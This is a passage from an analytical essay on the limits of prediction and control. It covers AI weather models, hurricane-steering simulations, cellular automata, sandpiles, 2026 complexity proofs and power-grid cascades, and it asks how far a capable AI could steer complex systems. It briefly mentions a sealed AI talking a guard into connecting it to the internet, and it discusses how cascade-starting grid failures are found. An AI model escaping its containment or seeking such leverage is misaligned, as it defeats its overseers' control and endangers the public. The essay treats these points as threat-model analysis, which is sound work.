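Vonich and Hakim tried to find out how much of the remaining error comes from not knowing the starting state. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere using GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They then compared the forecast with what had happened and calculated how a slight change to each starting number would reduce the error. They adjusted all the numbers and repeated the process dozens of times, beginning with the first two days of the forecast and gradually extending the period.

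They repeated this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold of usefulness for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33. Their changes to the starting states were typically no larger than the errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

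Vonich and Hakim needed the weather of the following weeks to find each starting state, so this was not forecasting. They presented it as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days, so that a forecaster with good enough measurements could in principle do as well. The alternative explanation is that the adjusted starting states partly compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, they gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, because a better estimate of the real atmosphere should help any good model. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62 per cent, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted numbers, which accounts for some of the gap.

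Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, using 36 starting dates from 2017. Adjusting only the starting state cut GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 per cent, and adjusting only the model, separately for each date, cut it by 76 per cent. A large improvement from either adjustment therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

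Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Some of the original gain was therefore real, or at least shared by two different models, but most was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit of predictability, because they can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting the starting state and how much from fitting it to one particular stretch of weather.

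### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason to doubt the 30-day result is that AI models may not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with initial errors a thousandth the size of today's. None reproduced the growth that the researchers' physics-based simulations showed.

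In Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora, tiny errors grew at the same slow rate as large ones, which would mean that better measurement could extend forecasts without limit. In some other models, tiny errors did grow quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise and was unrelated to storms or rain. For two of the models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examines four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and finds that they also have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth.

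Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both this failure and the models' accuracy to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without learning the errors they introduce. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them with about a seventh of the error of a network given the full data. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system.

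They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, small errors grow quickly, much as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can introduce a new error at each one.

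Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors might only weakly affect large weather systems, in which case AI models would lose little by ignoring them. The physics-based simulations are evidence against this. On present evidence, the limit for forecasting day-to-day details is still about two weeks, perhaps a little more. The best forecasts are useful for nine or ten days, so even a superintelligence with far better instruments might gain only about another week.

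AI models forecast the weather well partly because they leave out small motions. A tiny push would have to grow through those motions to have a large effect, so the missing growth matters more for steering than for forecasting.

### From von Neumann's hope to simulated hurricanes

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose group at Princeton produced the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, expected computers to make the weather controllable as well as predictable. The physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled von Neumann's reasoning that computers would predict the atmosphere where it was stable and, where it was unstable, identify the times and places at which a small disturbance could tip it one way or the other. Aircraft would then create the disturbance. Von Neumann planned this search for interventions before Lorenz showed how soon the forecasts it needed would fail.

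The first attempts to weaken hurricanes involved no such calculation. On 16 September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide, which makes water droplets freeze, into the ring of storms around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. The United States followed this with Project Stormfury, which began in 1962 and never established that the seeding worked, according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025).

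The American meteorologist Ross Hoffman returned to the idea of calculated pushes, proposing that people will be able to control the atmosphere with smaller changes as they observe and predict it more accurately. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues tested this on simulations of two 1992 hurricanes, Iniki in Hawaii and Andrew in Florida. They adapted a standard forecasting method called 4D-Var to find the smallest change to a simulation's starting state that would reduce wind damage a few hours later. Forecasters normally use the method to find the smallest change that makes a simulation fit the latest observations.

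In *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2011) report that temperature changes alone removed all damaging winds over land from the simulated Andrew six hours later, but two hours after that, damaging winds were spreading inland again. The changes warmed or cooled the air by more than 0.6 °C in some regions and formed rings around the storm. The rings moved inward and briefly converted the wind's energy into heat. In another experiment, the team made the simulated Iniki miss the island of Kauai, although this worked less well when they could change only the temperature.

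Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues call the energy required "enormous". They suggest that a solar power station in orbit could supply it by heating the air with microwaves, and that a typical station might deliver 6 gigawatts. A block of air 100 km square and 1 km deep weighs about 10 billion tonnes. Warming it by 0.6 °C takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ joules, and such a station would need nearly 12 days to deliver that much. In the simulations, the changes happened instantly and included cooling, which a microwave beam cannot do.

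The required energy fell by more than half when the team made the simulation's grid twice as fine, and they hoped this trend would continue. But a smaller push has to come earlier, so the forecast guiding it must stay accurate for longer. Hoffman and colleagues recognised this conflict, and noted that a hurricane's internal motions change within a day or less. They suggested either correcting the storm continually or altering the large-scale winds that steer it, which can be predicted further ahead.

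### Steering without perfect knowledge

Hoffman's simulations avoided the hardest part of the problem, because the controller had exact information about the simulated atmosphere. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a fairer test, the control simulation experiment. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller receives only measurements of it, which contain errors. It uses these to estimate the state of "nature", makes a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and picks out the best and worst outcomes. It then applies a small push in a direction based on the difference between those two forecasts, takes new measurements and repeats the process.

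Miyoshi and Sun tried this on Lorenz's three equations of 1963, whose solutions circle one of two centres and switch between them at irregular times. They wanted to keep the system circling the same centre, and small pushes often did so, though not always, even at the best settings. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes Sawada's later method, which uses information from all the forecasts instead of just two. This method was more reliable, needed smaller pushes, and worked with forecasts too short for the earlier one. Both methods steer the system using feedback, as does the control of chaos with small nudges.

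Japan's government supports this research through its Moonshot programme, which is exploring ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. For example, the programme funded *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), which includes control experiments on Lorenz 96.

Sawada and colleagues made what they believe is the first application of the approach to a realistic atmospheric model. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a grid with 5 km spacing. Every hour for three days, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The aim was to weaken the cyclone by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The best places the controller found were about 250 km from the centre, near the most active thunderstorms. Drier air there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, and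 the winds fell substantially. When the researchers restricted the controller to fewer and fewer places, it still succeeded until the restriction became very tight.

Earlier proposals to weaken a cyclone by cooling the sea would have had to treat an area of around 100,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues' controller could work with less than 1,000 at a time, because it kept shifting its target to wherever the storm was most sensitive. This targeting gives real leverage, but the intervention is still large in everyday terms. The controller removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water.

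### From the simulation to the sky

An AI model can make the search fast. Vonich and Hakim's procedure for finding starting states is in effect an intervention search, since it finds small changes to present conditions that lead to a chosen sequence of weather. Each search adjusted about 10 million numbers and took around four hours on a single graphics chip. This was fast because the computer can work out in one calculation how the result depends on every number, instead of testing them one at a time. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI forecasting models to search directly for ways to alter rainfall, because physics-based models need too much computation for rapid, large-scale experiments.

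But such a search may find weaknesses in the model instead of small changes that would have large effects in the real atmosphere. Most of the improvement that Vonich and Hakim found for GraphCast did not carry over to Pangu-Weather, and the real atmosphere differs from both. Testing a proposed change in a different model can help guard against this. Hoffman and colleagues did a version of this with their changes for Hurricane Andrew, which still worked fairly well in a simulation with a grid three times finer and more realistic physics.

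Sawada and colleagues' experiment shows how far even a careful simulation is from a real storm:

| | In the simulation | Over a real ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, every hour, with wind accurate to 0.1 m/s | Satellites and a few aircraft, with large gaps |
| Forecasts | The controller's model has the same rules as "nature" | Every model has errors of its own |
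| The push | Water vapour disappears at once from the chosen places | A surface film can cut evaporation by up to half, but only under ideal conditions |
| Moving the push | Possible every hour | Needs ships or aircraft that can keep up with the storm |
| Judging the result | Compare it with a run in which nobody intervened | Nobody can observe what the storm would otherwise have done |

Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that controlling cyclones is feasible in practice. Nobody has reported a field test in which small, calculated pushes steered real weather. People do seed clouds, but seeding tries to change a cloud directly and does not rely on chaos to amplify the effect.

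Even a successful field test would be hard to recognise, because storms often weaken or turn on their own. Hoffman and colleagues proposed starting with simple rain clouds. Researchers would first show that they could forecast untreated clouds with reliable probabilities, then check whether treated clouds fell outside the predicted range. Hoffman's group expected experiments on hurricanes to become possible in 10 to 20 years, and active control of large-scale weather in 40 to 50.

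## Cellular automata and sandpiles: when there is no shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, the same fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Nobody ever knows the exact state of the atmosphere, but an agent can know a cellular automaton's rule and exact starting state. It can then work out every later state without error, limited only by the amount of computation required.

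The simplest automata have a single row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Researchers call these the elementary rules and number them from 0 to 255. Rule 110 amounts to two instructions:

- A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black.
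- A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black.

All other cells keep their colour. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule gives:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000001 |
| 1 | 0000011 |
| 2 | 0000111 |
| 3 | 0001101 |
| 4 | 0011111 |
| 5 | 0110001 |
| 6 | 1110011 |

Between steps 4 and 5, for example, the three middle cells of the black run turn white because each has two black neighbours, while the white cell just to the left of the run turns black. On a longer row, the rule produces small patterns that travel across a regular background and collide.

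### Wolfram's claim

Many processes have a shortcut. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of bacteria that split in two every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one by one needs more than a million additions to count 20 generations. A program that doubles the total each time needs only 20 steps, and one that calculates 2²⁰ by repeated squaring needs fewer still.

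In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. He sorted automata into four classes. Those in the first settle into a uniform state, and those in the second repeat. Those in the third produce patterns that look random, and those in the fourth, which include Rule 110, mix order and disorder. Wolfram proposed that most automata in the third and fourth classes are irreducible. He also proposed that irreducible processes are common in nature, which would explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to predict. He considered irreducibility a more basic limit than chaos, and compared it to Gödel's theorem, which shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given set of axioms.

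However, a random appearance is poor evidence of irreducibility. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. A random starting row stays random-looking, and Tabatabaei Ghomi lists the rule in the third class. But there is a shortcut for jumping ahead by any power of two. To jump 8 steps, for example, apply the same rule once, using the current colours of the cells 8 places to the left and right instead of the immediate neighbours. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps give the row after 1,000 steps.

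### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest results concern Rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. So no shortcut as drastic as Rule 90's can work for every starting row of Rule 110. Such a shortcut would speed up every computation in the same way, which is impossible by a standard theorem.

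In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. An ordinary computer can solve a P-complete problem in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If using many processors at once could make solving one P-complete problem enormously faster, it could do the same for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a speed-up exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

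Wolfram's claim about nature goes much further. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, it rests on the conjecture that every process in an automaton or in nature is universal if it neither settles down nor repeats. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a handful of automata, and Tabatabaei Ghomi considers both the conjecture and its extension to nature open to objection.

A process proved to be irreducible could still be predicted, but the forecaster would have to do as much work as the process does. Running Rule 110 on 1,000 cells for a million steps takes a billion updates, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. If a physical machine ran the same cells at one step per second, the computer could forecast the machine's next eleven days in about a second.

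### Predicting less than everything

A forecaster may also not need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how often one can coarse-grain an automaton. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single new colour, and looked for a simpler rule that updates these colours without using the original cells. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying the result had to give exactly the same answer as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

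Israeli and Goldenfeld successfully coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. They failed with Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the mirror images and colour-swapped versions of these rules, 16 in all. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they only lacked the computing power to find a solution for these 16. They also argue that almost every automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale.

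Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. The resulting pattern looks random. But three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and those five only from seven. So every long black run loses one cell at each end per step. If the longest run in the starting row has 101 cells, you can tell without running the automaton that the last run of three or more will disappear at step 50. Israeli and Goldenfeld's version groups cells into blocks of three and counts a block as black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

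This forecast omits everything smaller than three cells, which is where all the complicated behaviour takes place. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed one small segment of a starting row under Rule 146, the differences spread without limit, but the coarse forecast stayed the same because the old and new segments both counted as white. An agent that cared only about long black runs would gain nothing from that change, even though it eventually altered the colours of a huge number of cells.

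Rule 184, a crude model of single-lane traffic, has a more useful coarse version. Each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld recorded only the number of cars in each pair of cells (zero, one or two) and obtained a three-colour automaton that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

With Rule 110, the results were much less useful. One exact simplification groups the cells in sixes but merges only two of the 64 possible blocks, so 63 remain. Another is completely predictable, but a forecaster learns from it only that the rule never produces the sequence white-black-white-black-white, which can therefore appear only at the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this prediction trivial. They also had to search for each simplification, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with block size. There are 65,534 ways to reduce blocks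 of four cells to two colours (leaving out the two that give every block the same colour), and more than four billion for blocks of five.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards, and considers several ways to define it. One uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This still allows different methods to work for large groups of cases. Another definition compares how quickly the computation that different methods need grows as the process runs longer. It guarantees unpredictability only over long times and for exact forecasts. Irreducibility therefore shows that a process is unpredictable only if approximate forecasts don't count, and by that standard every natural process is trivially unpredictable.

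This is a good reply to the claim that irreducibility would prevent an AI from foreseeing anything useful about a complex system. But the particular quantity an agent wants to forecast may still have no simple description. In a universal automaton, somebody could build a pattern that fills a large region with black cells if a long calculation gives one answer and leaves the region white if it gives another. Even the coarsest description of that region would then depend on the calculation. An agent would therefore have to find out, for each system and each question, whether a useful shortcut exists.

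### Sandpiles

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced a model in which one small change can have an effect of almost any size. Each square of a grid holds some grains of sand. A square with four or more grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge are lost. Someone adds grains one at a time, waiting for the toppling to stop before adding the next.

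Suppose that a grid of three squares by three has three grains on every square, and a grain lands in the centre. The centre topples and sets off the four squares beside it, which set off the corners and then the centre again. The avalanche involves ten topplings and ends like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the four squares beside the centre had held two grains each instead of three, the same grain would have caused only one toppling. If the centre had held two, the grain would have caused none.

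On a large grid, the pile builds up to a sensitive state in which avalanches of all sizes occur. Their frequency falls roughly as a power of their size, so large ones are much rarer than small ones. Bak and his colleagues called this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in the sizes of earthquakes and blackouts. In experiments in 1996, Vidar Frette and colleagues found the pattern in piles of long-grained rice but not in piles of rounder grains.

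In 1990 Deepak Dhar showed that one can calculate the model's average number of topplings per added grain by solving linear equations, without simulating any avalanches. On the grid of nine squares, a grain added to the centre causes 1.125 topplings on average. That average helps little in predicting the ten topplings above, which depended on how many grains were on each square.

To predict one avalanche, a forecaster generally has to simulate it. In 1999 Cristopher Moore and Martin Nilsson studied how hard it is to find the final state of any given pile, and the answer depended on the number of dimensions:

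| Dimensions | Finding the final state of a pile with n squares |
|---|---|
| One | Faster than simulation: about n log n steps on one processor |
| Two | Moore and Nilsson left this open |
| Three or more | P-complete, so a drastic shortcut almost certainly doesn't exist |

In three dimensions, lines of squares that are ready to topple can act as wires, and other arrangements can act as logic gates, so a pile can carry out a computation. The wires must be able to cross without interfering. In 2006 Eric Goles and Anahí Gajardo proved that avalanches can't cross this way in the ordinary two-dimensional model. They also proved that avalanches can cross if each square sends grains to squares two places away as well, which makes the problem P-complete. The ordinary two-dimensional case was still open in 2019, when Enrico Formenti and Kévin Perrot surveyed the field.

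The lack of a shortcut hardly matters for an agent that can see the whole pile. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, Dhar's equations give an average of about 35,000 topplings per added grain. To find the square where a single grain causes the largest avalanche, the agent could try a grain on each of the million squares. That would take about 35 billion topplings, which a desktop computer can simulate in minutes. But the agent would have to know the number of grains on nearly every square, and would have to search again after each avalanche because the pile would have changed. If it knew only the statistics, it could work out how often large avalanches happen but not where to start one.

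### Why choosing an action is harder than predicting its effect

Searching for one grain is easy because there are only a million candidates. Suppose instead that an agent can flip any five cells of a 1,000-cell row under Rule 110, and wants a certain cell to be black a million steps later. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose the five cells. Testing one choice takes about a second, so testing them all would take one computer about 260,000 years, or a million computers about three months.

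If the number of flips is fixed at five, the number of choices grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of cells. Doubling the row gives about 32 times as many choices and makes each test take twice as long, so the total work grows about 64-fold. If the number of flips may grow with the system, the problem becomes NP-hard in general, because a pattern in a universal automaton can act as a circuit that checks answers to a puzzle. Some cells hold a proposed answer, and an output cell turns black if it is right. Running the automaton once checks one answer quickly, but finding the flips that turn the output cell black means solving the puzzle, which can be any puzzle whose answers a computer can check quickly. In 1987, Frederic Green described an automaton for which it is NP-hard to decide whether any starting row leads to a chosen pattern after a given number of steps.

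The search can be far easier in a system with the right structure, such as Rule 90. Under this rule, flipping two cells changes a later cell if and only if exactly one of the flips would change it on its own. An agent can therefore solve linear equations to find a set of flips that produces a chosen row, if such a set exists. This takes well under a minute for 1,000 cells. Finding the smallest such set may be much harder. In 1978 Elwyn Berlekamp, Robert McEliece and Henk van Tilborg proved that finding the solution with the fewest changes is NP-hard for equations of this kind in general.

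A coarse description can also show that no small intervention exists. For a run of three black cells to survive 50 steps of Rule 146, the starting row must contain a run of at least 103. In a random row of 1,000 cells, the longest black run is usually about ten cells, so flipping five cells will almost certainly not produce a long enough run. The agent can work this out without testing any of the 8 × 10¹² ways to choose the five cells.

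More computing power alone may bring diminishing returns, as *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tries to show with chess. In its test, the chess program Stockfish searched 100 middlegame positions to different depths. Stockfish was about as likely to choose a top move after examining about eight million positions (2²³) as after examining about a billion (2³⁰). The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

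The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because its standard for a good move was Stockfish's own choice after searching for about four hours. The test therefore could not detect mistakes that Stockfish makes at every search depth. The paper notes that another program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, decisively beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second, but its neural network was much better at judging which ones were worth examining. A more capable agent may likewise improve its search by leaving out most candidates.

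### What the proofs of 2026 change

An agent that can't find the best intervention might settle for one that is nearly as good. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how close it can be sure of getting. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released an AI system's proof of it in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, it is therefore NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard method.

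One of these problems is Max Cut, where the goal is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method known since 1995 achieves, on average, at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Guaranteeing more than that on every network is now known to be NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, says that OpenAI's release also contains direct proofs for Max Cut and similar problems that don't rely on the conjecture.

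This may not restrict an attacker much, because 87.8 per cent of the largest possible effect could be more than enough. But not every intervention search has a good approximate method. In Max Cut, every link between the groups adds to the score, while an agent that needs one particular cell to turn black either succeeds or fails.

Another AI proof from October removed a reason to think that some searches can't be much faster than trying everything. The proof, from OpenAI, refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain that the hypothesis would have ruled out any large improvement on exhaustive search for finding k members of a network who are all linked to one another. They add that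 the hypothesis's consequences could still be true, and that the new method doesn't help with some other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip.

The new method also has little practical value. Its running time for n variables grows roughly as 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n). With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 970,000, compared with a million for trying every combination, and constants left out of this estimate could make it larger. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version will ever beat the method people already use, conflict-driven clause learning. Programs that use it work out why an attempt failed and then skip all others that would fail for the same reason. They often solve practical puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables, even though the problem is NP-hard.

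If P equals NP, there is a fast general method for every NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that none of OpenAI's early October results, including the Unique Games proof, brought an answer closer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Even after those proofs, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, judged P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine".

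Like the other results, a proof that P and NP differ would concern only the worst case. Fortnow asks what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. Nobody designed the atmosphere or a living cell to be hard to search, as people do with codes, so an agent looking there for small interventions with large effects may face many searches much easier than the worst case.

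### Could a small region control a large one?

In 2021 Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, asked how far a small part of a system could control the rest. His example was Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The Game of Life is universal, like Rule 110.

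Flint imagined a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the starting state of one corner, 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, and the rest start in random states the designer can't see. The goal is to make the whole grid look like a giant smiling face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The corner contains only one in every 10²⁰ cells, but its influence can travel one cell per step, so it has ample time to reach the far side.

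The corner has to work with almost any surroundings, so the designer can't rely on predicting what the random cells will do. The designer can instead fill the corner with a machine that observes its surroundings and reacts to them. A plan fixed in advance can therefore still steer with feedback if it starts a controller. In the story of the sealed AI, a remark that persuaded the guard to connect the AI to the internet would work this way, and would need far less foresight than a remark that set off a long chain of accidents.

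Flint left open whether any starting pattern could do this. Universality doesn't settle the question, because it only shows that a pattern can do any computation on an otherwise empty grid. Here the grid would be full of debris, and a single stray object can wreck most of the machines that people have built in the Game of Life. To survive, the pattern would have to clear the debris and repair itself, and it would also have to spread. Living things have done something similar on Earth, starting from a very small region, but the rules of the Game of Life may make this harder than the laws of physics do.

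### Can a computer model a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that a machine as intelligent as a human is mathematically impossible. They say the only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves. They hold that nobody can build such a model for any complex system, and that the brain is one. They conclude that an AI takeover is impossible and compare the idea to a perpetual motion machine.

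A system with no shortcut can still be modelled. A computer can run Rule 110 exactly, for example, although drastic shortcuts don't exist. This is only a limited objection to Landgrebe and Smith, who are concerned with natural systems, whose rules and states nobody knows exactly. The weather is a better test, because it is chaotic and turbulent, and Landgrebe and Smith use turbulence as an example of what mathematics can't master. Yet computer models can forecast it usefully for about nine days.

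Landgrebe and Smith could reply that weather models are only approximate and eventually fail. They would then face the choice Tabatabaei Ghomi describes for defenders of irreducibility. If a model has to be exact, almost all natural systems lack one, including many that engineers control every day. If an approximate model is enough, the claim that complex systems can't be modelled is false.

Their other premise, that a machine can reach human intelligence only by emulating the brain, has become hard to defend. Aaronson writes that his wife, Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The AI system that proved it did not contain a model of any human brain. The proof shows that a machine can outdo experts at difficult reasoning without a predictive model of how they think. One proof doesn't establish general intelligence in Landgrebe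 and Smith's sense, which includes coping with the world about as well as people do.

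## Power grids: finding the failures that spread

Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well, and a computer can often work out the immediate effect of a failure in milliseconds. Choosing which failures to test is harder, because the number of combinations is enormous and the state of the grid changes from minute to minute. The results also depend on data that only grid operators and power companies hold, and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that even they may lack some of the data they need.

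### How a failure spreads

Electric power flowing from a power station to a city divides among all the available paths, in proportions that depend on the physical properties of the lines. If one line fails, its share moves to the other paths almost at once. This may overload a second line, which heats up until an automatic safety device called a protective relay disconnects it. The power then shifts again and may overload a third line. This chain of failures is called a cascade.

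Suppose that three identical lines supply a city, and that each can carry up to 400 megawatts (MW):

| City's demand | Load on each line | Load on each remaining line after one fails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 MW | 250 MW | 375 MW | Both remaining lines hold |
| 900 MW | 300 MW | 450 MW | Both are overloaded |

At 900 MW, as soon as one of the overloaded lines disconnects, the last line has to carry the whole load and fails too. Every line was well within its limit before the first failure.

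Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. In the example, the rule limits the supply to 800 MW, two thirds of what the three lines could carry together. Protecting the city against the loss of any two lines would limit it to 400 MW, or one third. Lightning or faulty equipment can disconnect a single line on any day, but two unrelated failures at the same moment are much rarer, so operators usually accept that risk. The loss of k components at once is called an N-k contingency. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) reports that N-1 is still the main operating standard and that operators rarely check larger contingencies exhaustively.

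### Counting the combinations

The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a grid has 100,000 lines and that a computer can test any combination of failures in a millisecond:

| Lines lost at once | Combinations | Time on one processor | Time on a million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 seconds | almost none |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 58 days | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5,300 years | 2 days |
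| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 130 million years | 130 years |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10²² | 2.6 trillion years | 2.6 million years |

A millisecond per combination is an optimistic estimate for a grid of this size. The running times Mai and colleagues report for a tiny test network come to one to three milliseconds per combination, and those runs did not simulate the cascade that might follow.

The results would also be valid for only one state of the grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute for the power industry, says operators' software typically repeats its checks every five or ten minutes. The grid's state would change hundreds of times before a million processors had tested every set of three lines.

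Finding the worst combination of failures is NP-hard in general, but finding one severe combination may be quick. If one in every million combinations of three failures were severe, a computer testing them at random would need about a million attempts on average, or 17 minutes at a thousand tests per second. The search time therefore depends largely on how rare severe combinations are and whether they follow a pattern.

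### Which lines fail in a cascade

In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter looked for such a pattern in a model of the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of its three separate networks, covering different seasons and levels of demand between 2008 and 2013. In each trial they removed three lines at random and calculated how the power would redistribute. They then removed the line that would overheat first and recalculated, repeating this until no line was overloaded. If a network split into parts, they balanced supply and demand in each part separately.

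In their model, a line that starts at air temperature and carries a load P, above its limit C, overheats after a time

t = −τ ln(1 − (C/P)²)

Here τ is a constant that describes how slowly the line heats up. If τ is ten minutes, a line carrying 10 per cent more than its limit lasts about 17 minutes, and one carrying twice its limit lasts about three. Operators may therefore have time to relieve a mild overload before it causes a second failure.

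Only 10.8 per cent of the links between places ever had what Yang and colleagues call a primary failure, in which a line itself overheated. Secondary failures, in which a line lost power because others around it had failed, were nearly four times as common. A fifth of the links that had any primary failures accounted for about 85 per cent of them. On average, well under 1 per cent of lines were vulnerable in a given snapshot, which roughly means that they overheated in more than one trial in 2,000.

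Snapshots of the grid under different conditions had overlapping sets of vulnerable lines, but few lines were vulnerable in all of them. The average cascade was ten to a hundred times larger in some conditions than in others, and the same three failures could do no damage in one state of the grid but start a large cascade in another.

These results make part of the search much easier. For the smallest of the three networks, Yang and colleagues ran 5,000 trials per snapshot, covering fewer than one in ten million of the possible sets of three lines. By then, further trials added few lines to those that had already failed. So a modest random sample was enough to find most of the lines that tend to fail during cascades, though far too small to find every set of three whose loss would start one.

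The grid's owner benefits most from this, because strengthening a few lines could prevent many cascades. Yang and colleagues suggest prioritizing lines that have already suffered primary failures, but warn that upgrades could make other lines vulnerable.

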